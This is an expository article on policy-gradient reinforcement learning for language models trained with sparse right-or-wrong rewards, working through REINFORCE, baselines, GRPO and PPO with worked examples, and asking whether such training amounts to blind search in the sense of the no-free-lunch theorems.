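# Policy-gradient reinforcement learning under sparse reward: how blind is the search?

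## Learning from labels and learning from scores

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores for its actions, without examples of correct behaviour to copy. Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that sample behaviour from a model, score it, and change the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since 2024, such training has become central to making large language models that reason in text before they answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as examples. One reason it gives for the change is that a computer can check the results of many reasoning tasks, so nobody has to judge them by hand.

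Some critics call policy-gradient learning random search. Their point is easiest to see if we compare the method with the more familiar approach of training a network on labels.

### Parameters, losses and gradients

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large models have tens of billions or more. Training is the search for values that make the network perform its task well. It requires a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing and falls as its output improves.

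Suppose a small language model has to continue "7 × 8 =", and it gives probability 0.5 to 54, 0.3 to 56 and 0.2 to 63. The most obvious loss is 1 when the model's top choice is wrong, as it is here, and 0 when it is right. In the New York University lecture notes *Machine Learning*, Cho (2025) explains why this loss is nearly useless for training. A tiny change to any weight leaves 54 as the top choice, so the loss stays at 1. The function is flat almost everywhere, and the flat parts give no sign of where the sudden drops are. All one can do is try many settings of the weights and keep the best, which Cho calls black-box optimisation and describes as notoriously difficult.

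People who train classifiers therefore use a substitute, the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In the example that is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If a small change to the weights lifts the probability of 56 to 0.31, the loss falls to about 1.17. Now every weight has a slope. The gradient is the list of those slopes, one for each parameter, and each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient-descent step moves all the parameters a short way in the downhill direction:

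new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a positive number that sets the length of the step. It has to be small because the slopes describe the loss only near the current weights. If the slopes do not change too abruptly, a short enough step against the full gradient is guaranteed to lower the loss.

The gradient carries a lot of information even in this toy case. A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each candidate and then converts the logits into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the candidate's probability, minus 1 if the candidate is correct. That gives +0.5 for 54, −0.7 for 56 and +0.2 for 63. A gradient-descent step of size 1 on the logits would change the probabilities to about 0.28 for 54, 0.56 for 56 and 0.15 for 63. This one labelled example raises the probability of the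 right answer and lowers the probability of both wrong answers, with the more probable mistake falling more.

In practice, training adjusts the network's weights, not the logits directly. Backpropagation finds the slope of the loss for every weight in a single backward pass by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the loss back towards the input. Because the training set may contain billions of examples, practitioners draw a few at random for each step and average their gradients, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Supervised learning therefore also follows a noisy estimate of the gradient, so noise alone cannot be what distinguishes it from reinforcement learning.

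### Next-token training

Language models read and produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes existing text and at each position computes a probability for every token that might come next. The label is the token that actually comes next. The loss for a passage is the sum of the negative log-probabilities the model assigns to the labels.

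This works because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss splits into one term per position. A passage of a thousand tokens supplies about a thousand labels, and at each one the gradient reaches every candidate in the vocabulary, as it reached 54, 56 and 63 above. Supervised fine-tuning, which usually follows pretraining, applies the same loss to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In both stages, the model processes the correct text up to some point and the loss compares its prediction with the correct continuation, so the model doesn't have to produce an answer of its own.

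The drawback is that somebody must already have the correct text. For a hard problem a worked solution may be expensive or may not exist, even where checking an answer is easy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, had a further objection. They suspected that training a model to reproduce human reasoning would hold it to human ways of reasoning, and for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they left out supervised fine-tuning and went from pretraining straight to reinforcement learning. (Their main model, DeepSeek-R1, went through alternating rounds of both.)

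### Learning from a mark

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate learning from scores with a person looking for mobile-phone reception. The person walks about and watches the signal-strength indicator. Each reading rates only the place where the person is standing, so it doesn't show where the best spot is or even which direction to walk next. To find out about another place, the person has to go there. In a supervised version of the task, the person would get a list of locations with the best spot in each already marked.

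A mathematics problem that Guo and colleagues print puts a language model in the walker's position. If *a* is greater than 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*? The correct answer is (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2. The model receives the question and generates a response one token at a time, each time drawing the next token at random from the probabilities it has just computed. Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for this:

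- The **policy** is the model seen as a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the actions are next tokens.
- An **episode** is one complete attempt, from the question to the score. Here it is one sampled response.
- The **horizon**, written *H*, is the number of actions in an episode. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew during training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.
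- An **outcome reward** is a single score at the end of the episode.

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one simple version of the scoring. The model must put its final answer in a box, and a program compares the contents with the known answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also rewarded for following the required format, but its accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, regardless of the reasoning.

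A response might try to solve the problem by squaring both sides twice, which gives *x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + *a*² − *a* = 0. The roots of this equation add up to zero because it has no *x*³ term, so the response might give 0 as its answer. Its algebra is correct until the last step, which overlooks that squaring has introduced extra roots, and three of the four fail the original equation. The response gets a mark of 0, the same as a completely irrelevant response would. The mark doesn't show that the last step was wrong or what the correct answer is. A response that reached the right formula through a lucky slip would get a 1, and that mark would apply equally to all of its tokens.

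*Learning Through Exploration*, a lecture script from Boston University, identifies two obstacles to treating the score as a loss and backpropagating from it. The first is that the score comes from outside the network, from a checker, a game or the physical world, so the learning algorithm has no formula to differentiate. The second is that the policy assigns probability to many actions but samples only one, and the score applies only to that one. If the model in the earlier example samples 54 and receives a 0, the score rules out 54 but doesn't distinguish 56 from 63, whereas the label showed whether each of the three was correct.

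A sparse reward is in effect the flat right-or-wrong loss that Cho warned against, but with no label to build a smoother substitute from.

### Pass rates and sparse rewards

The pass rate, *p*, is the probability that one sampled response to a given problem is correct, and it varies smoothly with the policy's weights. With marks of 1 and 0, the pass rate equals the expected reward, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) explains, so a policy that maximises one maximises the other. (Some trainers give wrong answers −1 instead of 0. The expected reward is then 2*p* − 1, and the best policy is the same.) To calculate the pass rate, multiply each possible response's probability under the policy by its mark and add up the results. The marks are fixed at 0 or 1, but the probabilities change gradually as the weights change. In the "7 × 8" example the pass rate is 0.3,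 and a slight change of weights could make it 0.301. So the pass rate has a gradient even though no individual mark has one, and policy-gradient algorithms estimate it from sampled episodes.

The number of episodes a policy-gradient method needs depends heavily on how often the model succeeds, and long tasks can make success rare. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with chess puzzles in which the model received a reward of 1 if every move in its line matched the solution and 0 otherwise. If a model found each move with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would complete a five-move line 59% of the time and a twenty-move line 12% of the time. This calculation is a simplification, since real moves are not independent and the model in the experiment also generated a reasoning trace before its moves, but it shows roughly how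 an all-or-nothing reward can make success rarer on longer tasks.

The term "sparse reward" is used in two senses. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), it means right-or-wrong marks given once per response, in contrast to "dense" rewards, which give credit for partial progress. The narrower sense, which is more useful for judging how well a search can work, also depends on the policy. A reward is sparse in this sense when almost every episode the current policy produces gets the same score, usually zero, so the same marking scheme can be sparse for a weak model and informative for a stronger one. The paper also describes the extreme case, in which the starting model gives the target so little probability that it may never produce it, and then never receives a signal to learn from.

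A related measure, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability *p*, pass@*k* equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularised the measure with Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. The paper showed three problems on which Codex's chance of passing the tests in one attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The remaining columns below are calculated from these three probabilities.

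| Pass rate | Average attempts to first success | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.17 | 5.9 | 0.84 | above 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

Nobody knows the true pass rate of a real problem, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead drew *n* = 200 responses per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and computed the chance that *k* responses picked at random from the 200 would include at least one correct response.

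Repeated sampling can solve many more problems without any further learning. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. The weights were identical in both cases, so the whole gain came from sampling more and using the tests to pick out a success. Reinforcement learning instead aims to change the weights so that a single attempt succeeds more often. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its average pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This large rise alone doesn't show how many of those problems the model before this training would have solved within a hundred attempts.

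### The question

A supervised learner working on the equation above would receive a written solution with the correct token at every position, and could compute the gradient of the loss at each position with respect to the weights. A reinforcement learner generates perhaps a thousand tokens and receives a single score for the whole attempt, with no corrections. Does that make reinforcement learning a blind search?

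Outcome-reward training is now a standard stage in making reasoning models. *Einstein World Models* (2026) mentions this in passing, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with such a stage. People's views of how strongly this training searches affect what they expect it to find. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few processors, has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", while Guo and colleagues credit the same kind of training with problem-solving strategies that nobody had explicitly taught their model.

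## How REINFORCE turns a score into an update

The pass rate has a slope for every weight, but nobody can calculate these slopes exactly, because that would mean summing over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible responses of just ten tokens. A policy-gradient algorithm instead uses a short piece of algebra to estimate the slopes from the few responses it has sampled.

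### The derivation

Let τ stand for an episode, *p*(τ) for its probability under the current policy and *R*(τ) for its score. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward:

*J* = Σ *p*(τ) *R*(τ), summed over all possible episodes

The symbol ∇ means "the gradient with respect to the policy's weights". It acts only on the probabilities, because the scores don't depend on the weights:

∇*J* = Σ *R*(τ) ∇*p*(τ)

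Sampling can't estimate this sum yet. An average over sampled episodes counts each episode in proportion to its probability, and the factor *p*(τ) has disappeared. The rule for differentiating a logarithm brings it back. Since ∇log *p*(τ) = ∇*p*(τ) / *p*(τ), we can write *p*(τ) ∇log *p*(τ) in place of ∇*p*(τ):

∇*J* = Σ *p*(τ) *R*(τ) ∇log *p*(τ) = E[*R*(τ) ∇log *p*(τ)]

E[…] is the average over episodes drawn from the policy. REINFORCE estimates the gradient by running the policy a few times, multiplying each episode's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, even if each batch contains a single episode.

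Statisticians call ∇log *p*(τ) the score function. It is the direction in which a small change of the weights most increases the probability of the sampled episode. The name is confusing here because the function does not involve the reward.

One difficulty remains. The probability of an episode depends on the environment as well as on the policy. Suppose a language model is working in a computer terminal. It starts in some state *s*₁ and takes an action *a*₁, the computer responds with a new state *s*₂, and so on. The probability of the whole episode is a product:

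*p*(τ) = P(*s*₁) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *a*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × …

The π factors are the policy's own probabilities. The P factors describe how the computer behaves, and nobody has a usable formula for them. But the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the weights appear only in the π terms. Every P term has a gradient of zero and drops out:

∇log *p*(τ) = ∇log π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) + ∇log π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) + … + ∇log π(*a*_H | *s*_H)

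The learning algorithm can compute each of these terms by backpropagation through the policy. When a model answers without using tools, the environment is trivial anyway, because the next state is the old text with one token appended.

Episodes in the "7 × 8" example are one token long, so we can check the result by hand. The score function with respect to the logits is 1 − p for the sampled token and −p for each other token, where p is that token's probability. If the model samples 56, the reward is 1 and the update is −0.5 for 54, +0.7 for 56 and −0.2 for 63. If it samples 54 or 63, the reward and the update are both 0. The model samples 56 with probability 0.3, so the average update is −0.15 for 54, +0.21 for 56 and −0.06 for 63. Differentiating the pass rate directly gives the same three numbers.

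### Where the method came from

In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) named this family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". That is, the change in a weight equals the learning rate times the reward (minus an offset, the baseline discussed below) times the score function. Some older learning rules are special cases, including one for a simple automaton that chooses between two actions.

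Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, both for single actions and for episodes with one reward at the end. He also pointed out that the episodic case needs little bookkeeping. The score functions don't depend on the reward, so a program can add them up during the episode, keeping one running total per weight, and multiply the totals by the reward when it arrives.

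The identity behind REINFORCE applies to any model whose parameters affect a probability distribution. This way of estimating gradients is also called the "likelihood-ratio method", and *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) gives "likelihood ratio" as another name for the score function.

### What the algorithm differentiates and what it only evaluates

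REINFORCE differentiates the policy's log-probabilities. It only evaluates the reward and the environment: a program runs them and records what comes out.

Two reward functions that agree on the sampled episodes produce the same REINFORCE update, however much they differ elsewhere. Suppose a car's controller samples a steering angle of 10 degrees and receives a reward of 0.6. An angle of 11 degrees would have earned more under one reward function and less under another. The two functions have opposite slopes at 10 degrees, but REINFORCE uses only the 0.6, so it changes the weights in the same way for both. The training runs would diverge only after the controller sampled an angle at which the rewards differ.

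Some other algorithms do use the slope of the reward. *Policy gradients*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, derives a formula for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. The formula uses the chain rule to multiply the slope of the expected return with respect to the action by the slope of the action with respect to the weights. Williams described a similar method for random actions. If the controller chooses its angle as *y* = μ + σ*z*, where *z* is random noise from a fixed distribution, then *y* changes smoothly with μ and σ, and the reward's slope can be propagated back through *y* to the weights.

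Both routes need actions that can vary continuously and a reward, or a learned model of it, that has a slope with respect to those actions. Tokens don't qualify because they are discrete, so there is no way to take a small step from the token 54 toward 56. Williams noted that when a unit can output only 0 or 1, the slope of the reward with respect to that output may be unrelated to the slope the learner needs.

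### A choice between two actions

The noise in REINFORCE is easiest to see in a policy with a single weight *w* and two actions, A and B. The policy chooses A with probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*w*), a formula known as the sigmoid, and otherwise chooses B. The score function is 1 − *p* after A and −*p* after B. If A earns a reward *r*A and B earns *r*B, one episode gives one of two estimates:

- after A, which happens with probability *p*: *r*A (1 − *p*)
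- after B, which happens with probability 1 − *p*: −*r*B *p*

Weighting each by its probability gives the mean, *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*A − *r*B). This is the true gradient. It is positive whenever A is the better action, and it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The variance simplifies to

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*) *r*A + *p* *r*B]²

which depends on the size of the rewards themselves. Take *p* = 0.3. With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the mean is 0.21 and the variance is about 0.10. Now add 10 to both rewards. A is still better by 1, so the mean is still 0.21, but the variance rises to about 24. The update is now +7.7 after A and −3 after B. Since the policy chooses B 70% of the time, most updates make the worse action more likely. The larger and rarer updates after A only just outweigh them.

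### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

Subtracting 10 from both rewards would undo the damage, and we can show that a subtraction of this kind never changes the average update. Multiply each action's probability by its score function and add up the results:

Σ π(*a* | *s*) ∇log π(*a* | *s*) = Σ ∇π(*a* | *s*) = ∇ Σ π(*a* | *s*) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the logarithm rule from the derivation in reverse. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The expected score function is therefore zero, so if every action received the same reward, the updates would cancel out on average.

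A baseline *b* is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before multiplying by the score function. Its average contribution to the update is zero, because it equals *b* times the expected score function, which is zero. The proof requires that *b* not depend on the sampled action. If *b* always equaled the reward just received, for example, every update would be zero. Keane and Gao show that in an episode of many steps, the baseline for each action may depend on anything that happened before that action.

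In the two-action example, subtracting a baseline *b* from the reward changes the bracket in the variance formula to (1 − *p*) *r*A + *p* *r*B − *b*. The table gives the results for *p* = 0.3.

| Rewards for A and B | Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 7.70 | −3.00 | 0.21 | 24.0 |
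| 11 and 10 | 10.3 (the average reward) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.7 (the best possible) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

With the average reward as baseline, the update makes A more likely whichever action the policy chooses. If it chooses B, the reward of 10 is below average, so the update makes B less likely. Williams noted that any baseline between the two rewards has this effect. Without a baseline, if the rewards are always positive, the weight follows a random walk that tends towards the better action but has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. A baseline can therefore change the outcome of training even if it doesn't change the mean update.

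The best baseline removes the noise here only because there are two actions and the rewards are fixed. Cho derives the general formula, which is an average of the rewards weighted by each action's probability times the squared length of its score function. Nobody can compute this for a language model, because it would require scoring every possible response. The usual substitute is the expected reward, which Cho shows minimises an upper bound on the variance. Keane and Gao found that the two baselines usually reduce variance by similar amounts, although the best baseline is arbitrarily better on some constructed problems.

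### Comparing responses to the same question

The number that multiplies the score function in the update is called the advantage. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write several algorithms for training language models in one form: sample *M* responses to a question, give each a weight, and move the parameters along the weighted average of the responses' score functions. The algorithms differ in how they choose the weights.

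A simple choice is the leave-one-out baseline, which for each response is the average reward of the other *M* − 1 responses to the same question. The responses are sampled independently, so the baseline doesn't depend on the response it applies to, and the average update stays correct. Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct. For a correct response, 1 of the other 7 is correct, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. For an incorrect response, 2 of the other 7 are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29.

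Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, instead subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself. This breaks the independence rule, but it only multiplies the leave-one-out advantage by (*M* − 1)/*M*, which is 7/8 here. The update therefore points the same way and is slightly shorter.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.43 in this case.

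| Advantage | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with no baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| Reward minus group average | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The division multiplies everything in a group by the same factor, so it changes how much each question counts relative to the others. The factor is 2 when half the responses are correct and about 3 when one in eight is. Davis and Recht show that, as a result, GRPO maximizes a different function of the pass rate. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. In both versions, a group produces no update if all its responses get the same score, and all the tokens in a response share one advantage.

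### PPO's clipping and critic

Early systems for training language models on human feedback relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO extends REINFORCE with a way to reuse episodes for more than one update and a second network that predicts rewards.

Generating long responses is expensive, so trainers would like to take several steps with each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. PPO corrects for this with a ratio, ρ, the probability that the current policy gives a sampled token divided by the probability it had when it was sampled. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, set out the objective, which PPO maximises on average over the sampled tokens:

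min{ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*}

*A* is the token's advantage, ε is a small number, and "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits. This looks very different from reward times score function, but its gradient is not. The logarithm rule gives ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π, so wherever the clip has no effect the gradient is

ρ × *A* × ∇log π

At the first step ρ is 1, and the expression is just the advantage times the score function. Later the ratio rescales it.

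Clipping removes some tokens' terms from the gradient. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.30 when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, its gradient becomes zero once the probability rises above 0.36. If its advantage is negative, its gradient becomes zero once the probability falls below 0.24. The minimum in the formula makes these limits one-sided, so if the probability of a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.20, the update can still push it back up. GRPO uses the same clipped objective with its own advantages.

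PPO's second network, the critic, predicts at each token the reward that the policy will eventually earn, given the text so far. It is trained to reduce the squared error of its predictions, which serve as a baseline that can vary within a response. For example, in the response to the square-root equation that does its algebra correctly and then overlooks the extra roots, the critic might predict 0.4 up to and including the mistake and 0.05 after it. Subtracting these predictions from the final mark of 0 gives an advantage of −0.4 to the tokens up to and including the mistake, and −0.05 to later tokens.

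PPO can also use the critic in place of the final mark, which researchers call bootstrapping. Each token's advantage is then the change in the critic's prediction from just before the token to just after it. The correct algebra would get an advantage of about zero and the mistake would get −0.35, which is much closer to how a teacher would mark the solution. However, the critic's errors now bias the average update, and taking more samples does not remove this bias. PPO usually takes a weighted average of estimates that rely on the critic to different degrees, and a setting called λ controls the weights. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline and this source of bias disappears.

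PPO's policy update uses the critic's predictions as plain numbers, just as it uses the marks. Although the critic is a differentiable network, PPO doesn't differentiate it to improve the policy. The critic therefore changes the multiplier on each token's score function, but not the score function, which comes from the policy.

After DeepSeek-R1, most open-source developers dropped the critic, citing its memory use, complexity and unreliable predictions. Wei and colleagues tested this choice in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which does not, the same policy objective, so the methods differed mainly in their advantage estimates. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 or 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of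 1,024 or more. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

These results probably overstate the critic's benefit somewhat, because it had access to reference answers or grading tests that the policy did not. The terminal comparison also rests on one training run per setting. Still, the pattern fits the theory that a critic reduces noise, which matters most when samples are few, and that larger batches reduce noise without one. In the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342.

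## Four things "blind" can mean

Neither a baseline nor a critic gives REINFORCE the slope of the reward. Whether that makes it a blind search depends on what "blind" means, and people use the word for at least four different shortcomings. The person walking about in search of phone reception could have any of them:

- **No slopes.** The indicator has no arrow pointing towards better reception. In general, the search receives values of the objective without its derivatives. Benjamin Recht's argument that policy gradient is random search starts from this shortcoming.
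- **Uninformed guesses.** The person picks the next spot at random, although a hilltop is more promising than a cellar.
- **Noisy steps.** The readings flicker so much that the walk is mostly random wandering, with a slight drift towards better reception.
- **No foresight.** The person has no map of the hills and masts, and so can't work out what the reception will be like somewhere before going there.

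A search can have one of these shortcomings without the others. A habit of walking uphill would make the person's guesses better informed, but it wouldn't give them the slope or a map. A compass that always pointed towards better reception would give them the slope, but they still wouldn't know where the walk would end.

### Seven methods compared

Uniform guessing tries random settings of the weights, each equally likely, and keeps the best one found. It has all four shortcomings.

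Mutation and selection starts from one setting of the weights, makes a few copies with small random changes, and keeps the best copy. Evolution strategies also score randomly changed copies, but they average the changes, counting the high-scoring ones more, and move the weights along that average. Both methods choose their changes without regard to what is likely to help. Evolution strategies are less noisy because they average over many copies instead of relying on a single winner.

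A planner, such as a chess program, is at the other extreme. It has a model of how its world works and tries out sequences of moves in the model before it makes one.

In the table, "yes" means that the method is blind in that sense.

| Method | No slopes | Uninformed guesses | Noisy steps | No foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mutation and selection | Yes | Yes | Yes, with many weights | Yes |
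| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Depends on the number of copies | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Yes | Depends on the policy | Depends on pass rate, horizon and batch size | Yes |
| REINFORCE with a critic | Yes | Depends on the policy | Depends, but usually less noisy | Partly |
| Supervised gradient descent | No | No | No, on the full training set | Yes |
| Planner | Often | No | No, if its model is accurate | No |

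REINFORCE's guesses are sampled from its policy, so they are as good as that policy. An untrained language model looking for one particular ten-token answer is practically guessing uniformly among 10^50 possibilities. A model with a pass rate of 0.3 on the same question already puts 30% of its probability on the correct answer, usually because of pretraining.

The noise varies just as widely. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 0, the variance of one update divided by the square of its mean is (1 − *p*)/*p*. For the signal to match the noise, we need to average two or three episodes when *p* is 0.3 and about a thousand when *p* is 0.001.

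The foresight column is about the training algorithm. A model trained with REINFORCE may well plan ahead within a response, but REINFORCE doesn't predict how the policy will behave after an update. Neither does supervised gradient descent, which follows the local slope regardless of how that changes the model's behaviour on other text. A critic adds a little foresight because it predicts the final reward from an unfinished response, but in the algorithms described so far it doesn't compare the actions the policy might take next.

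A lack of slopes doesn't by itself make a search a poor one. A chess planner has no slopes to follow, because the result of a game is a win, a draw or a loss and can't be differentiated. Nobody would call a program that looks ten moves ahead blind for that reason.

### The park bench and the no-free-lunch theorems

Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* illustrates blind search with a scene from the film comedy *UHF*. A blind man with a Rubik's cube sits on a park bench beside a friend. He gives the cube a random twist and asks, "Is this it?" The friend answers "Nah", and the blind man tries again.

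In Culberson's formal version, an algorithm submits a string of *n* binary digits to an environment, which returns a value for it. They have no other contact. He calls this the black-box or blind search model. "Blind" here means that the search receives values but no slopes. The man on the bench also guesses at random, but the model lets an algorithm choose its strings by any method.

But cleverness doesn't help if the values have no pattern. Culberson proves this by imagining an adversary inside the black box who makes up a random value whenever the algorithm submits a new string. The values then don't depend on which strings the algorithm chose, so every algorithm that avoids repeats can expect the same results. Making up values this way is equivalent to drawing a function at random from all possible functions, so these algorithms all do equally well when averaged over every function. This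 is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s.

Suppose one of the eight three-digit binary strings is the best, and each is equally likely to be it. Any search that never repeats a string will find the best one after 4.5 tries on average, whatever order it uses. With 30 digits there are about a billion strings, and a thousand tries have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the best one.

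Seeing only rewards does not by itself prevent a method from beating guessing. Besides a lack of slopes, the No Free Lunch theorem needs a set of problems in which the values already seen carry no information about the rest. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, explains that the set must be "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling any problem's values among the points of the search space always gives a problem that is also in the set. All algorithms perform equally on average over a set if and only if it meets this condition.

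Pass rates don't meet this condition, because they vary smoothly with the weights. After a shuffle, three neighbouring settings of a weight might have pass rates of 0.3, 0 and 0.9, which doesn't happen in an ordinary language model. For objectives defined on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorems exist apart from a few extreme cases. McDermott notes that other mathematicians dispute how to frame the question for real numbers, and that in practice computers work with a finite set of numbers.

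Wolpert uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a tool for proving things about other cases, without claiming that it is true (*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020). His main conclusion is that a search algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. He also warns that showing that real problems have structure doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm might suit a different structure. Hill-descending beats hill-ascending on the problems people care about, but the two perform equally well on average over all possible functions.

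McDermott is less worried about this, arguing that general-purpose algorithms may already fit the problems of interest because researchers have spent decades keeping the ones that worked and dropping the others. The theorems allow one algorithm to beat random search on every problem that anyone wants to solve. Both authors accept the mathematics and would attribute an algorithm's success to its fit to the problem. For REINFORCE, that fit can come from the policy, which makes some responses more likely than others, and from the fact that its probabilities change smoothly with the weights.

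The no-free-lunch theorems also have a counterpart for supervised learning. Scientists often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, in which they test each algorithm on data held back from training and pick the best. Wolpert shows that picking the worst would do equally well on average over all possible problems. The theorems therefore don't justify calling reinforcement learning blind without saying the same of supervised learning.

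### How far a random step gets

Methods that change the weights at random make less progress per step than methods that follow the gradient, and the gap grows with the number of weights. On a loss that slopes evenly, like a tilted plane, in *n* dimensions, one for each weight, a gradient step of length 1 goes straight downhill. A step of length 1 in a random direction has *n* components, whose squares add up to 1 by Pythagoras's theorem. Since no direction is special, each square averages 1/*n*. The downhill component is one of these, so its typical size is 1/√*n*.

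With 10,000 weights, a random step moves about a hundredth as far downhill as a gradient step of the same length. Half of all random steps go uphill, and the search has to reject or reverse them. The calculation assumes that steps of equal length are comparable in every direction, which fails if the network is far more sensitive to some weights than to others.

Random steps do even worse on a curved loss. Sideways movement leaves the loss unchanged on a plane but raises it in a valley, so a random step has to be shorter. In a bowl that curves equally in all directions, the best random step is shorter than the gradient step by another factor of about √*n*, and progress falls to about 1/*n* of the gradient step's.

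Such a search still has a direction. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for small mutations, mutating a network's weights and selecting by loss is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) extended the analysis to a parent with several offspring, where the best offspring replaces the parent if its loss is no higher than the parent's.

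We can see why by splitting each mutation into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. For a small mutation, only the part along the gradient affects the loss, so selection favours offspring that moved downhill. Selection has no effect on the sideways parts, which point in random directions and cancel out over many runs. On average, the search therefore moves straight downhill without computing a gradient. Whitelam tested this on a network with 241 weights, and the loss averaged over 480 runs closely followed that of noise-free gradient descent with steps of fixed length, until the gradient became too small compared with the mutations.

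A single run looks very different from the average. Suppose a network has a million weights and each mutation changes every weight by a random amount with standard deviation σ. With one offspring per generation, a successful mutation moves the network about 0.8σ downhill and about 1,000σ sideways in a random direction.

How much this slows learning depends on the shape of the loss. Whitelam estimates the slowdown relative to gradient descent as

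2π × (sum of the curvatures) / (largest curvature)

where the curvatures measure how sharply the loss bends along each of its *n* principal directions. If they are all equal, the slowdown is 2π*n*, or about 6 billion for a billion weights. But neural networks usually have a few sharply curved directions and a great many nearly flat ones, and sideways movement along a flat direction does little harm. Whitelam cites measurements in which the *k*-th largest curvature is roughly proportional to 1/*k*^*a*, with *a* between about 0.8 and 1.3. For a billion weights, the formula then gives a slowdown of about 2,000 at the lower end of that range and about 25 at the upper end.

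These are much better odds than 6 billion, but the estimate assumes a bowl-shaped loss with fixed curvatures, which real networks may not have. Whitelam calls it a scaling argument, not a proof. The estimate also assumes that the search can measure the loss exactly. With right-or-wrong marks, the search has to estimate each copy's pass rate from samples. If the pass rate is about 0.3, bringing the standard error down to 0.001 takes about 210,000 independent responses, so detecting a small improvement by comparing two copies would require a very large number of responses.

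The 1/√*n* figure doesn't carry over directly to REINFORCE, which makes its random choices among tokens and not among changes to the weights.

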